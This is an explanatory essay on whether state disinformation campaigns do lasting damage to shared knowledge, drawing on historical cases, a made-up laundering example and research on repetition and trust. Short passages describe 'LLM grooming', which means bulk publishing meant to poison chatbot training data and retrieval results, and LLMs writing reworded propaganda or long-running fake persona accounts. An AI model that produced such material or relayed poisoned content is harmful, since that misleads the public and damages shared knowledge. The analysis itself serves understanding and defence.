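# Lasting damage to shared knowledge from state disinformation, and what AI changes

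## What state disinformation is and what it can damage

State disinformation is material that a government spreads knowing it is false or misleading, usually abroad and usually through people or outlets that hide the government's role. *Inside the disinformation forever war* (Walton, 2020) traces the practice in Russia to at least the eighteenth century and dates a special Soviet office for it to 1923. The European Union's diplomatic service detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, aimed at more than a hundred countries (EEAS, 2026). A few stories have kept believers long after the state that spread them was gone, including the Soviet claim that American scientists built the AIDS virus. It is disputed whether years of such campaigns do lasting harm to what a society knows, partly because "harm" can mean different things.

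### The vocabulary

Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, complained that the field had no common terminology. Walton, for example, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that a government spreads openly. More commonly, disinformation means false or misleading material spread by someone who knows it to be so, and misinformation means the same kind of material spread by someone who does not. The same sentence can therefore be disinformation when an intelligence officer writes it and misinformation when a teacher who believes it repeats it.

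A campaign's sponsor is the state or service that starts and pays for it. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually disguised effort by a state or its contractors to change what people abroad believe or do. It can rely on true material if the audience does not know who supplies it. This is why EEAS defines its own term, "foreign information manipulation and interference", by manipulative and coordinated behaviour rather than by falsehood.

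The Soviet services used the name "active measures" for covert political operations abroad, though some of the techniques were open. Godson (2017), in *Disinformation*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, wrote that their aims included influencing another government's policy, setting nations against each other and undermining confidence in a country's leaders and institutions. Disinformation was one of several tools. Cull, Gatov and colleagues (2017), in *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda*, also list front organisations, forgeries and "agents of influence", some of whom did not know that a foreign state was helping them. Walton writes that Soviet bloc officials got American signatures to forge by sending Christmas cards to diplomats and waiting for the replies.

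A secret 1972 KGB dictionary, which Walton quotes, defined disinformation as a way to give the enemy a wrong picture of reality so that the enemy would make decisions that helped the Soviet Union. By that definition, a belief that lingered for thirty years after the decision would have been a by-product.

### An invented campaign, step by step

Sponsors rarely spread a claim under their own name. They launder it, passing it through intermediaries until its origin is hard to see. *Information Laundering in Germany* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020) describes this process using the three phases of money laundering: placement, layering and integration. The following case is made up, but its techniques are real.

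A state wants its neighbour to cancel a treaty that lets an allied navy use the harbour of a small port town. That spring sixty people in the town fall ill, and the health service traces the illness to spoiled shellfish. The outbreak is useful to the sponsor, because a lie needs something true to hang on. (The KGB, according to Walton, made it a policy never to build a story out of nothing.)

In the placement phase, the sponsor's officers write an article claiming that solvent leaked from the navy's depot into the tap water and that the health service covered it up. They attach a forged laboratory memo and place the article on an obscure news site in a third country, under the name of an invented doctor.

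Layering takes a few weeks. A blog translates the article and drops the word "alleged". A research institute that is only a single web page cites the blog. Twenty more sites, all run from one office, copy the institute. The sponsor's state broadcaster then announces that foreign media are reporting a leak, a form of repackaging that the KGB called the "echo effect". The copies link to one another but not to the sponsor. Carrasco Rodríguez traced five real stories about or within Germany and found that between 7 and 46 media outlets handled each one. She chose cases that involved a network of actors, so ordinary stories may well pass through fewer outlets.

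Integration begins when a genuine but understaffed newspaper in the port town runs a piece on the "water controversy". A councillor asks a question about it. A father who has read the paper warns other parents at the school gate not to let their children use the drinking fountain. He is sincerely worried and has never heard of the sponsor. If the sponsor stopped paying at this point, the story would continue to spread.

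### Democracies do it too

Democracies can follow the same sequence. *British "Black" Productions* (Cormac, 2022) examines around 350 operations between 1951 and 1977 in which Britain spread propaganda through forgeries and invented groups, mostly against Soviet activity in Africa and Asia. Much of the content was broadly accurate but attributed to a false source, and the purpose was often to provoke a reaction, sometimes violence or racial tension. One of the invented groups, the Freedom for Africa Movement, was convincing enough that the Soviets forged a pamphlet in its name (Cormac, *Hans Welser and John Rayner*).

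The American case is much more recent. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reports that the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first vaccine available in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X and dates the campaign from spring 2020 to mid-2021. The Pentagon defended the campaign, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024).

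Some people would excuse one of these and condemn the other. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* offers three tests for judging such operations: whether the origin is open, how good the content is, and what the audience is being urged to do. Many of the British pamphlets would do fairly well on content but fail on origin. These features matter more to lasting damage than the sponsor's form of government, since a Filipino who put off a vaccination ran the same risk whoever wrote the post.

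### Knowing things on other people's word

The father at the school gate could not have tested the water himself. Hardly anyone could, and people cannot personally check most of what they know. Lipton (1998) points out in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that people depend on others even to know their own birthday and who their biological parents are. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case of learning something because somebody said it. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most of them agree it is an important source of knowledge. They disagree about when a hearer has the right to rely on it.

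The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views of when a hearer may believe what others say. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves come from testimony. Critics reply that in its general form this asks too much, because checking Alice means relying on Bill, checking Bill means relying on Carly, and nobody has time to confirm history, medicine and biology in person. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it (a "defeater"). Their critics reply that this permits gullibility, since it lets a reader believe a random blogger by default.

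A sponsor can exploit either rule. If hearers need positive reasons to believe a speaker, the sponsor can fake those reasons, as with the invented doctor and the one-page institute. If hearers may believe by default, the sponsor can fake a reason for doubt. A careful resident who sees a convincing fake memo about a cover-up is no longer justified in taking the health service at its word, even though the service has done nothing wrong. The most useful point from the philosophy seems to be that a campaign can make sensible people lose knowledge they had.

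Shared knowledge consists of the facts that most members of a society accept and rely on each other to accept, together with the institutions and records that establish them. It depends on institutional trust, which is the readiness to accept what a health service, a newspaper or an election office says without checking it. That trust has to be warranted, because people who trust a lying ministry don't gain much knowledge from it.

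Since about 2020, a small policy literature has treated shared knowledge as something to protect, under the name "epistemic security". *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it can dependably protect the ways in which its members produce, share, find and judge reliable information. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, Seger (2026) defines epistemic security more simply as a society's collective ability to produce and use information that deserves trust. The argument in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) rests on the claim that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, and does not assume that things are especially bad now or about to get much worse. The same paper lists influence operations and the erosion of trust in expertise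 as separate threats, which is right because trust can erode without a foreign sponsor.

### Three kinds of damage

Ten years later, one woman in the port town still believes that solvent got into the water. That false belief is the only lasting damage to her, since she trusts the health service on everything else and takes her children there.

Her neighbour always thought the solvent story was silly, but the quarrel over it left him feeling that officials hide things. When the health service tells the town to boil its water, he ignores the notice. He believes nothing false about the depot, but he has stopped believing a reliable institution, and this may harm him more than the woman's error harms her. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a similar case from 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, a British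 bank that was solvent. A real fall in its share price had made the rumours plausible. Seger does not attribute them to a state.

Disinformation can make a record harder to learn from even if nobody believes it. Suppose nobody in the town read the twenty copied sites. They are still online, and a student who looks up the outbreak finds twenty pages about a leak and one scanned bulletin about shellfish. Archives, reference works, the web and the text that AI developers collect can all fill up with disinformation in this way.

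Lost trust is the hardest of these to measure, because it counts as damage only where the institution deserved the trust. A Filipino who read in 2024 about the US military's disinformation campaign on vaccines, and now discounts what the US military says about health, has good reason to. A poll that asks only whether people trust an institution would record the same answer from that person as from someone who ignores a boil-water notice out of unwarranted distrust.

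Damage to the record matters more than it used to because many people now consult the record through chatbots. Chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train an LLM on an enormous body of text, the training data, by adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the next word well. The model picks up facts as a side effect. If thousands of pages follow "the capital of France is" with "Paris", the model will too. It keeps no list of which page each fact came from, and its numbers normally stay fixed until the developers train it again. False text in the training data can therefore affect answers for as long as the model is in use, and deleting the original page doesn't undo this. Chatbots can also use retrieval, in which software searches the web when a user asks a question and copies current pages into the model's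 input for it to use in its answer. False text found this way can affect an answer within hours of publication, but it stops doing so when the page vanishes or search engines rank it lower. Publishing in bulk to get text into training data or search results is called LLM grooming. EEAS suspects the Russian network Portal Kombat of doing this, and researchers have begun to audit chatbots for the effects.

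### Scale and persistence

Scale is how much a sponsor produces, and persistence is how long and how continuously it does so. Scale gets most of the attention because it yields impressive numbers. According to the Soviet Communist Party, the KGB sponsored 4,865 articles, 1,500 radio and television programmes and 70 books and brochures in 1981. EEAS counted 10,500 active channels in 2025. These figures need some care, because the KGB had good reason to count its output generously, and EEAS found 88% of its material on X, which it attributes partly to X's data being easier to access than other platforms'.

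Volume and persistence do not always go together. Britain's 350 operations over 27 years average about one a month. By contrast, nearly half of the incidents EEAS recorded in 2025 were responses to particular events, such as elections or breaking news, and a burst of that sort may be over in a week. The argument that damage accumulates depends on persistence, so a large count for a single year does little to support it.

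Neither quantity measures effect. Cormac writes that by the early 1970s British propagandists could count the press coverage of their forgeries but struggled to prove that any of them had led to an outcome, and they lost much of their budget. Godson, who takes active measures very seriously, told the senators that "some of it is effective, some just a nuisance".

### Where the two views part

Researchers disagree about whether persistent campaigns do cumulative damage or have small effects that people overrate. Godson leans towards cumulative damage, at least about history, and thinks the Soviets almost shifted the political balance of postwar Western Europe. Lanoszka (2019), in *Disinformation in international politics*, is sceptical. He argues that disinformation fails to change a target state's alliances and armaments because people discount what adversaries tell them, already have their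 own prejudices, and can take countermeasures. He tested this on Russia's campaign against the Baltic states, where he thought success most likely, and found the strategic effects exaggerated. But the port town suffered a different kind of damage, and Lanoszka could be entirely right about the balance of power even if false beliefs, distrust and a spoiled record accumulated. Whether they do accumulate depends on the answers to five questions.

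1. Why do some falsehoods last? Long repetition by a sponsor may have fixed them in place, or they may have suited a grievance that would have kept some such story alive anyway.
2. Do campaigns lower trust in institutions, or does trust fall for domestic reasons while the campaigns run alongside?
3. How fast do the effects fade once exposure stops? If each campaign leaves a residue, decades of them add up. If the effects vanish within weeks, a sponsor has to start again every time.
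4. Does AI give sponsors more influence, or only more volume?
5. Does state-made text change what chatbots tell people, and does it do so on subjects that people actually ask about?

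## The case that long campaigns do cumulative damage

People who believe in cumulative damage usually concede that a single operation achieves little, but they argue that the effects of thousands add up. *What Is Disinformation?*, Rid's introduction to a 2020 history of active measures, reports that Ladislav Bittman, a Soviet bloc disinformation officer who defected in 1968, put the Cold War total at more than ten thousand. Rid thinks that campaigns on this scale attack a "liberal epistemic order", a political system whose citizens trust courts, scientists, civil servants and investigative reporters to settle facts, and wear it down "slowly, subtly, like ice melting". A contested election, for example, ends peacefully only if people trust the counting and the press coverage at a moment of great uncertainty.

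Rid also writes that scholars and the public have forgotten most of the century's operations. Most of the stories therefore can't be what accumulates, so the argument has to rest on something else. It is roughly that repetition makes a claim seem truer. Local people adopt some of the claims and no longer need the sponsor, and the sponsor can reuse old stories with little effort. A public that meets many fabrications starts to discount true reports too, and institutions regain trust more slowly than they lose it. AI then removes the limits that labour and time used to impose. The evidence for these steps is very uneven. Psychologists have run well over a hundred studies on repetition, while the step about regaining trust rests mostly on reasoning.

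### Repetition makes a claim seem truer

Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, described how Russian propaganda since the 2008 invasion of Georgia had become rapid, continuous and repetitive, spreading through many channels at once with little regard for truth or even consistency. They argued that psychology explains why this method can work, contrary to the standard advice on persuasion: a flood of messages uses up the audience's attention and drowns out rivals, a claim gains credibility when it seems to come from many sources, and repetition makes it familiar.

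People are more likely to believe a statement when it is repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is sensible as long as most of what they hear repeatedly is true.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested whether people find fabricated headlines more accurate after seeing them once, using examples from the fact-checking site Snopes. In their main experiment, 949 online participants saw six true and six fabricated headlines in the format of Facebook posts and said whether they would share each one. After about a minute of other questions, they rated the accuracy of those twelve headlines and twelve new ones on a scale from 1 to 4. Fabricated headlines averaged 1.65 when new and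 1.77 when participants had seen them before, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). The number of participants who rated the fabrications as accurate on average was 38 for new headlines and 73 for those they had already seen.

Half the participants had seen the fabricated headlines with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warning lowered accuracy ratings a little, but having seen a headline before raised its rating almost as much with the warning as without it. Repetition even raised ratings for headlines that went against a participant's own politics. In a second experiment with headlines, the researchers brought people back after a week. Fabricated headlines had an average rating of 1.60 if they were new, 1.66 if people had seen them once and 1.70 if they had seen them twice. Only absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, were no more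 likely to be believed after repetition.

Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is smaller for news. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. For headlines it was 0.17, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.34. State fabrications often allege a secret plot, so research on conspiracy theories is especially relevant. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, matched conspiracy claims with equally plausible false trivia and showed them to 296 Americans. One repetition raised the perceived truth of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point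 scale, and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

Most participants in such studies are online volunteers or students. Lyons (2023) also found the effect in three nationally representative American surveys, using real political headlines and a gap of about two weeks. It was strongest in people over 60, though the differences by age were small.

The cumulative argument depends heavily on how much later repetitions add to belief. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure trivia up to 27 times and asked them a week later how true it seemed. Belief kept rising with repetition, but along a logarithmic curve, with the largest step at the second encounter. On such a curve, someone who has heard a story twenty times must hear it about twenty more times to gain as much belief as the first telling produced. Belief does accumulate,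 but a sponsor gains much more by reaching new listeners than by repeating the story to old ones.

Three other findings limit what repetition can do for a sponsor. Repetition seems to help true statements about as much as false ones, so a health service that repeats itself benefits too, and the sponsor gains an advantage only where people hear from it more often, as they did online in the port town. Repetition also affects people much less if they judge a claim's truth when they first see it. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.10 in that case, against 0.47 after passive reading. Finally, greater belief need not change what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, participants who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than those who saw them once (2.56 against 2.18), but their intentions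 to get vaccinated were no different.

### Local people take the story over

A campaign's sponsor pays to repeat a claim only when it does the repeating itself. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 260 participants, in which people were more likely to share a statement they had seen before because it seemed more accurate to them. Each person who shares the statement then exposes others to it for a first or second time.

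Whether locals take up a story depends on how well it fits what they already think. Bittman told Rid that successful disinformation must "at least partially respond to reality, or at least accepted views". *Ukraine's Support Coalition and the Long (Info) War* (Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen, 2025) includes two German examples that fit this rule. In 2016 Russian media amplified a hoax that men of Arab origin had kidnapped and assaulted a thirteen-year-old Russian-German girl. Anti-migrant demonstrations followed, and German neo-Nazis attacked a refugee reception centre. In August 2022 pro-Russian Telegram accounts posted an out-of-context clip in which the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, seemed to put Ukraine above her own voters' wishes. Accounts connected with extremists and fringe parties spread it to larger platforms, where a hashtag calling for her resignation trended.

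The historian Douglas Selvage describes a loop of this kind in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. The KGB cited American conspiracy theorists, and American conspiracy theorists then cited texts from the KGB's campaign. The KGB also noted with pleasure that foreign journalists were reporting the claims unprompted.

The better a story fits local grievances, the more likely it is that a similar story would have circulated without the sponsor. Selvage himself says that the KGB picked up accusations Americans were already making. To attribute the damage to the sponsor, one has to show that the sponsor added something that lasted, such as a specific culprit, a forged document or an audience in other countries.

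### Old stories and old audiences get used again

During the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, Selvage says, Russian state outlets spread reports that the United States had created the virus to kill Africans. Similar claims about Covid-19 followed, and he was surprised to see Beijing adapt the old Soviet story. A sponsor that reuses a story doesn't have to invent one, and some of the audience will find it familiar. *The effects of repetition frequency* suggests that reusing a story in a new crisis is a better use of effort than telling it to the same people for the thirtieth time, since each crisis brings in people who have never heard it.

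Sponsors can also reuse audiences. Shackelford and colleagues report that many Polish social media accounts and group pages that had spread Covid-19 disinformation switched to attacking support for Ukraine soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022. After Germany blocked the Russian broadcaster RT that month, pro-Russian blogs and Telegram channels reached wide audiences with the Kremlin's themes. Reuters counted 27 such channels with a combined total of about 1.5 million subscribers, though one person can subscribe to several.

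This seems to me the best argument against judging campaigns one at a time.

A Covid-19 campaign may change no minds about vaccines and still gather followers that a campaign about Ukraine uses two years later. An evaluator who measured only opinions about vaccines would record the first campaign as a failure. Shackelford and colleagues complain that analysts tend to study particular platforms, events and techniques and neglect these longer effects. They concede that the exact impact on public opinion is hard to establish, because the campaigns target people who already have a grievance.

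### Readers who meet many fabrications discount true reports

Suppose the port town's newspaper is right 90% of the time. A resident who has no idea whether the harbour beach is safe starts at even odds, then reads in the paper that it is unsafe. The paper would report this 90% of the time if the beach were unsafe and 10% of the time if it were safe, so her belief that it is unsafe should rise to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90.

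Suppose the sponsor now starts publishing under the paper's name. In 2023 French authorities exposed a Russian campaign, "Doppelgänger", that had duplicated the websites of *Le Monde* and the French Foreign Ministry. Suppose also that 20% of the items about the beach under the paper's name are fabrications that always call it unsafe, and that the resident can't tell which they are. If the beach is unsafe, the chance that an item says so is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. If the beach is safe, the chance that an item calls it unsafe is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. After reading one item that calls the beach unsafe, she should put the probability that it is unsafe at 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28), or 0.77. If half the items are fabrications, that probability falls to 0.63.

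| Share of items that are fabrications | Belief after one report | How often a reader who goes by the paper is right | Independent reports needed for about 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 90% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 82% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 70% | 4 |

The resident is right to be more cautious. If she kept believing such reports with 0.90 confidence, she would be overconfident, because only 77 in a hundred of them would be true. Even so, she is wrong about the beach more often than before, and she finds true reports in the real newspaper less persuasive, though the newspaper has not changed. She can make up the difference by reading more, if the reports are independent. Laundering undermines that independence, since twenty copies from one office provide no more evidence than one report.

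This mechanism does not need anyone to believe the sponsor's story, so it also explains how a flood of inconsistent claims could do harm. Shackelford and colleagues mention the many alternative explanations that spread online after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Repetition can't do much to make people believe a dozen explanations that contradict one another, but together they can persuade a reader that no account is worth much. Rid writes that partial or delayed exposure of a campaign can also serve the attacker's interests. A public that learns of one forgery has a reason to suspect others.

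Real readers may not behave like the resident, however. In the main experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw warnings on the fabricated headlines rated true headlines at 2.67 on average, the same as people who saw no warnings. Six warnings in one sitting did not make them more suspicious of real news. Years of warnings might, but testing that requires field evidence on trust.

### Trust is quicker to lose than to regain

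Kondratov and Johansson-Nogués (2022), in *Russia's Hybrid Interference Campaigns in France, Germany and the UK*, distinguish vertical trust, between citizens and institutions, from horizontal trust, between citizens. They argue that the two support each other, so a campaign that erodes one puts the other at risk. They conclude that Russian interference causes turbulence in the short term and "might" erode both kinds of trust in the longer term.

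One reason the loss would last is that routine good conduct is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a resident sees the forged memo about the solvent leak and thinks it twenty times more likely to surface if the health service is dishonest than if it is honest. She also assumes that an honest service gets 99% of its routine notices right, and that a dishonest one, which lies only when it has something to hide, gets 95% right. Each accurate notice then favours honesty by only 99 to 95, so it takes 73 in a row to cancel the memo's effect. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever liars tell the truth most of the time. If she stops reading the notices, as her neighbour has, she never sees the evidence that would change her mind.

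Proof that the memo is a forgery would undo the damage much faster, since the resident could disregard the memo. So the damage is slow to repair mainly when nobody exposes the forgery, or when the exposure doesn't reach the people who saw the memo. Rid thinks the deceiving state is also harmed, because bureaucracies that deceive for years reshape their own culture around deception and undermine the legitimacy of public administration at home.

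### AI removes the limits of labour and time

Keeping a disinformation campaign going used to mean paying people to run it. Walton writes that the KGB expected its political officers abroad to spend about a quarter of their time on active measures. The internet cut the cost, and Rid argues that it turned a slow, skilled and labour-intensive craft into fast, low-skilled work done remotely. Even so, the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St Petersburg, employed hundreds of people to write its material.

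An LLM can do most of that writing. It can also reword a claim endlessly, so that investigators can't find the copies by searching for identical sentences. Rewording probably doesn't make the claim less persuasive. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repeating a claim word for word and repeating its gist, although only 16 of their 366 results tested the gist. A sponsor could have an LLM pose as a local resident and post about football and the weather for ten years before using the account for anything. It could do this even in small languages and small towns that were never worth an officer's time.

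This step holds only if labour limited the campaigns. If the audience's attention was the limit, producing text with less labour only adds text that nobody reads. The same doubt applies to AI swarms, which are large groups of automated accounts that coordinate with one another.

### The weakest premise is exposure

This argument assumes that enough people see the material. In the experiments on repetition, researchers could control for this. Hassan and Barber kept each statement on the screen for four seconds, and Pennycook and colleagues removed participants who admitted skipping through the headlines. A state sponsor can't control whether people read what it publishes. Part of the Portal Kombat network published more than 150,000 articles in three months of 2023, according to Shackelford and colleagues, but that figure doesn't show how many people read them.

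The number of believers a sponsor gains depends heavily on reach. In the main experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, seeing fabricated headlines earlier raised the number of people who rated them as accurate by 35 out of 949, or 3.7 in a hundred. At that rate, if 2% of adults in a country with 50 million adults read a fabricated headline, the sponsor gains roughly 37,000 believers, fewer than one adult in a thousand. If half of them read it, the gain is over 900,000. That difference in audience matters more than any plausible correction to the size of the repetition effect.

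One reply from defenders of the cumulative view is that local people spread the stories themselves. Demonstrators did this in Germany in 2016, when many people who had never looked at a Russian outlet must have heard the story. This is true of stories that catch on, but it doesn't establish how many do.

The other reply is that people can discount true reports without ever meeting a fabrication, if they believe fabrications are common. Suppose 2% of the items under the newspaper's name are fabrications, but the resident has heard so much about disinformation that she assumes half are. Her belief in a report is then 0.63 when it should be 0.88. Rid says that many close observers of the investigation into Russia's 2016 election interference exaggerated the effects of a campaign that was "designed to be overestimated". If he is right, alarm about disinformation causes some of the lost trust,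 and people who warn the public about disinformation can add to the damage by overstating how common it is.

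## The case that the effects are small and trust falls for other reasons

A sceptic can accept every laboratory result on repetition and still doubt that state campaigns do lasting harm, because a campaign must also reach people who might change their minds. On this view, scandals, policy failures and partisan conflict cause most of the damage that worried observers blame on foreign services. Colley (2026) writes in *Counter-FIMI*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, that almost a century of research on political communication points to limited effects in most cases.

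### Few people see the material, and many of them already agree

In *Disinformation: What did we learn from the year of elections?*, a talk on covert online campaigns, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro (2025) judged that people often overstate their impact. He said Americans' direct exposure to them is tiny, so if the campaigns work in the United States, they must work some other way. He also reported that most states had given up on such campaigns abroad and that by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones, though many states still run them at home. Governments that had found a cheap way to change foreign opinion would presumably have kept using it, so either the campaigns didn't work well or the governments got better at hiding them.

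The people who do see the material are an unusual group. According to Re: Russia's *Mistrust Makers*, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts before the 2016 American election, and strong Republicans saw the most. If three-quarters of a fabricated headline's million readers already believed something similar, the sponsor would gain closer to 9,000 new believers than 37,000.

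A state may use disinformation only to rouse people who already agree with it. Lanoszka replies that such people must already be close to acting. Nazi Germany backed the Sudeten German Party in Czechoslovakia in the 1930s, but many Sudeten Germans were already mobilising over land reforms and mass unemployment.

### Foreign persuasion is hard, at least about alliances

In Lanoszka's theory of why disinformation fails, the sponsor faces a dilemma. Audiences discount a message that obviously serves the sponsor's interests, but a message disguised well enough to pass as local opinion repeats what local people are already saying and goes unnoticed. Polarisation makes it harder to avoid both failures, since most people have already taken a side.

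The dilemma is convincing for opinions but weaker for invented facts. Nobody in the port town was saying that solvent had leaked into the water until the sponsor made it up, and laundering hid the claim's source, so the story was new and also seemed local.

Lanoszka's evidence comes from the Baltic states between 2014 and 2017, when NATO was sending troops there and Russian-language media were attacking the deployment. The four most common hostile themes contradicted one another, portraying NATO as both too weak to defend the region and an aggressive threat to Russia. Most of the articles were shared fewer than twenty times. Support for NATO membership in Lithuania was 81% in December 2015 and rose slightly over the following year. Defence spending also rose. Confidence in Estonia's state institutions rose in 2017, which counts against the idea that the campaign was weakening it.

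These figures can't show what would have happened without the campaign. Russia had just annexed Crimea, which was reason enough for its neighbours to buy weapons, and if the campaign slowed the increase a little, the figures would not reveal it. Lanoszka acknowledges that the proper test would compare similar groups with and without exposure over time, and says it would be very costly. His data also leave unexplained why 78% of Estonian speakers in Estonia had confidence in NATO, against 24% of Russian speakers. Russian media may have helped to cause that gap, or it may be much older than the campaign.

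Lanoszka also points out that people who remember Soviet occupation have good reason to distrust Moscow. The failure of Russian disinformation in Lithuania is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in countries without that memory.

### Trust has other causes

The share of French people with a favourable opinion of the United States fell from 52% in 1964 to 22% by early 1967. The KGB was running active measures in France at the time, but the historian Christopher Andrew, quoted in *Cause for concern* (Hoyle and Šlerka, 2024), attributed the drop partly to the Vietnam War and thought the KGB's influence on French opinion was "doubtless not decisive".

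Lanoszka applies the same reasoning to slow erosion. He argues that if a state's institutions do lose legitimacy after years of hostile campaigns, the main cause may be whatever already made the society vulnerable. A health service that had covered up a scandal, for example, would lose trust even without a hostile campaign, and the cover-up would make people more likely to believe a hostile state's forged memo. Someone who looked only at the timing could easily conclude that the forgeries caused the loss of trust.

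The newest version of this argument comes from an exchange in *American Psychologist*. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, criticised what they called the "minimizing position". Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, replied that widespread willingness to believe and act on falsehoods is a sign of deeper problems, such as polarisation or mistrust, which explain both the beliefs and the behaviour. On their view, misinformation shapes the specific false belief, such as that vaccines cause autism, but it does not follow that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answered that the influence runs both ways, and that a fair estimate of misinformation's effects has to include indirect ones.

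Altay and Mercier's concession matters because, if falsehoods shape what people wrongly believe, a sponsor can damage shared knowledge by spreading a specific false belief, even if nobody behaves differently. On their account, the woman in the port town believes in the solvent because of the sponsor, while her neighbour's distrust of officials probably has older roots. Their argument supports the claim that trust falls for other reasons much better than it supports the claim that the effects on belief are small.

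### Demand may be the limit

Sceptics think that demand for falsehoods, rather than the labour of producing them, limits what campaigns can do. People who trust the health service don't look for stories about its failings, and people who distrust it and enjoy such stories can already find more than they have time to read. Another hundred thousand articles therefore wouldn't change what either group reads.

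Before the 2024 elections, prominent commentators predicted a wave of AI-made falsehoods. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the predicted effects had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Their evidence covers only one year's elections and models much weaker than today's. AI-written arguments do shift opinions in controlled experiments, but the participants in those experiments have agreed to read them.

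The demand argument works best for subjects such as immigration, where people can already find material to suit any view. It works badly when people want an explanation that doesn't exist yet. When sixty people in the port town fell ill, their neighbours searched for the reason, and for a while there was almost nothing to find. Researchers call a topic with so little reliable material a data void. Searches on it return whatever there is, so one article can matter a great deal. Breaking news often creates data voids, and small towns and languages with few speakers probably have many permanent ones.

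### Sponsors overstate their own success

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow contractor behind the Doppelgänger campaign, suggest that states may keep paying for these campaigns without knowing whether they work. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video from the first leak, made in the style of a film trailer, that shows the agency's head in a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concluded in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact.

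A second leak followed in 2026, and this one included the agency's own case studies. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, report two of them:

| Fabricated story | Views claimed | Views from the project's own contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's president bought his mother two flats in Dubai | 86 million | 10 million |
| Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, bought a villa in France | 10.6 million | 2 million |

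So the agency counted its contractors' own posts as part of its reach. Armenia has only about three million people, so most of the claimed views must have come from abroad or from people who saw the story several times. Pashinyan then won the June 2026 election decisively, which was not the result the agency was paid to produce, though the story may still have hurt him.

The operation also recorded press coverage as success in its internal files. In September 2025 its agents left severed pig heads outside mosques in and around Paris. The internal report on this ends with a long list of news articles, according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026). After another operation, a participant in the leaked chats wrote proudly that "Deutsche Welle is writing about us." The KGB measured success in a similar way. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB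 defector, said that an officer could easily count the articles a recruited journalist published, but that nobody could say how much of the European peace movement's growth the KGB had caused.

A contractor has good reason to exaggerate to the officials who fund it, and those officials have little reason to check. Rid's article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), about the first leak, argues that Russia's propagandists mislead the Kremlin as well as the West. Lanoszka suggests that a government may also continue disinformation campaigns because the real audience is at home, where it gains from appearing to fight back against foreign enemies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly sees the Kremlin's information war as mainly a way to protect the regime, and warns that treating the West as its chief target exaggerates Moscow's power.

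All this removes one argument for large effects, that states would not pay for disinformation that didn't work. It doesn't show that the effects are small, because a contractor who exaggerates may still have some real successes. One possible success appears in the first leak. According to FinChannel's copy of RFE/RL's report, the agency claimed in its records to have made a meme mocking Ukraine's president that Elon Musk shared on X, where it got 86,000 reshares. If the claim is true, Musk's one careless share did more for the agency than most of its websites did.

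### Alarm may do some of the damage

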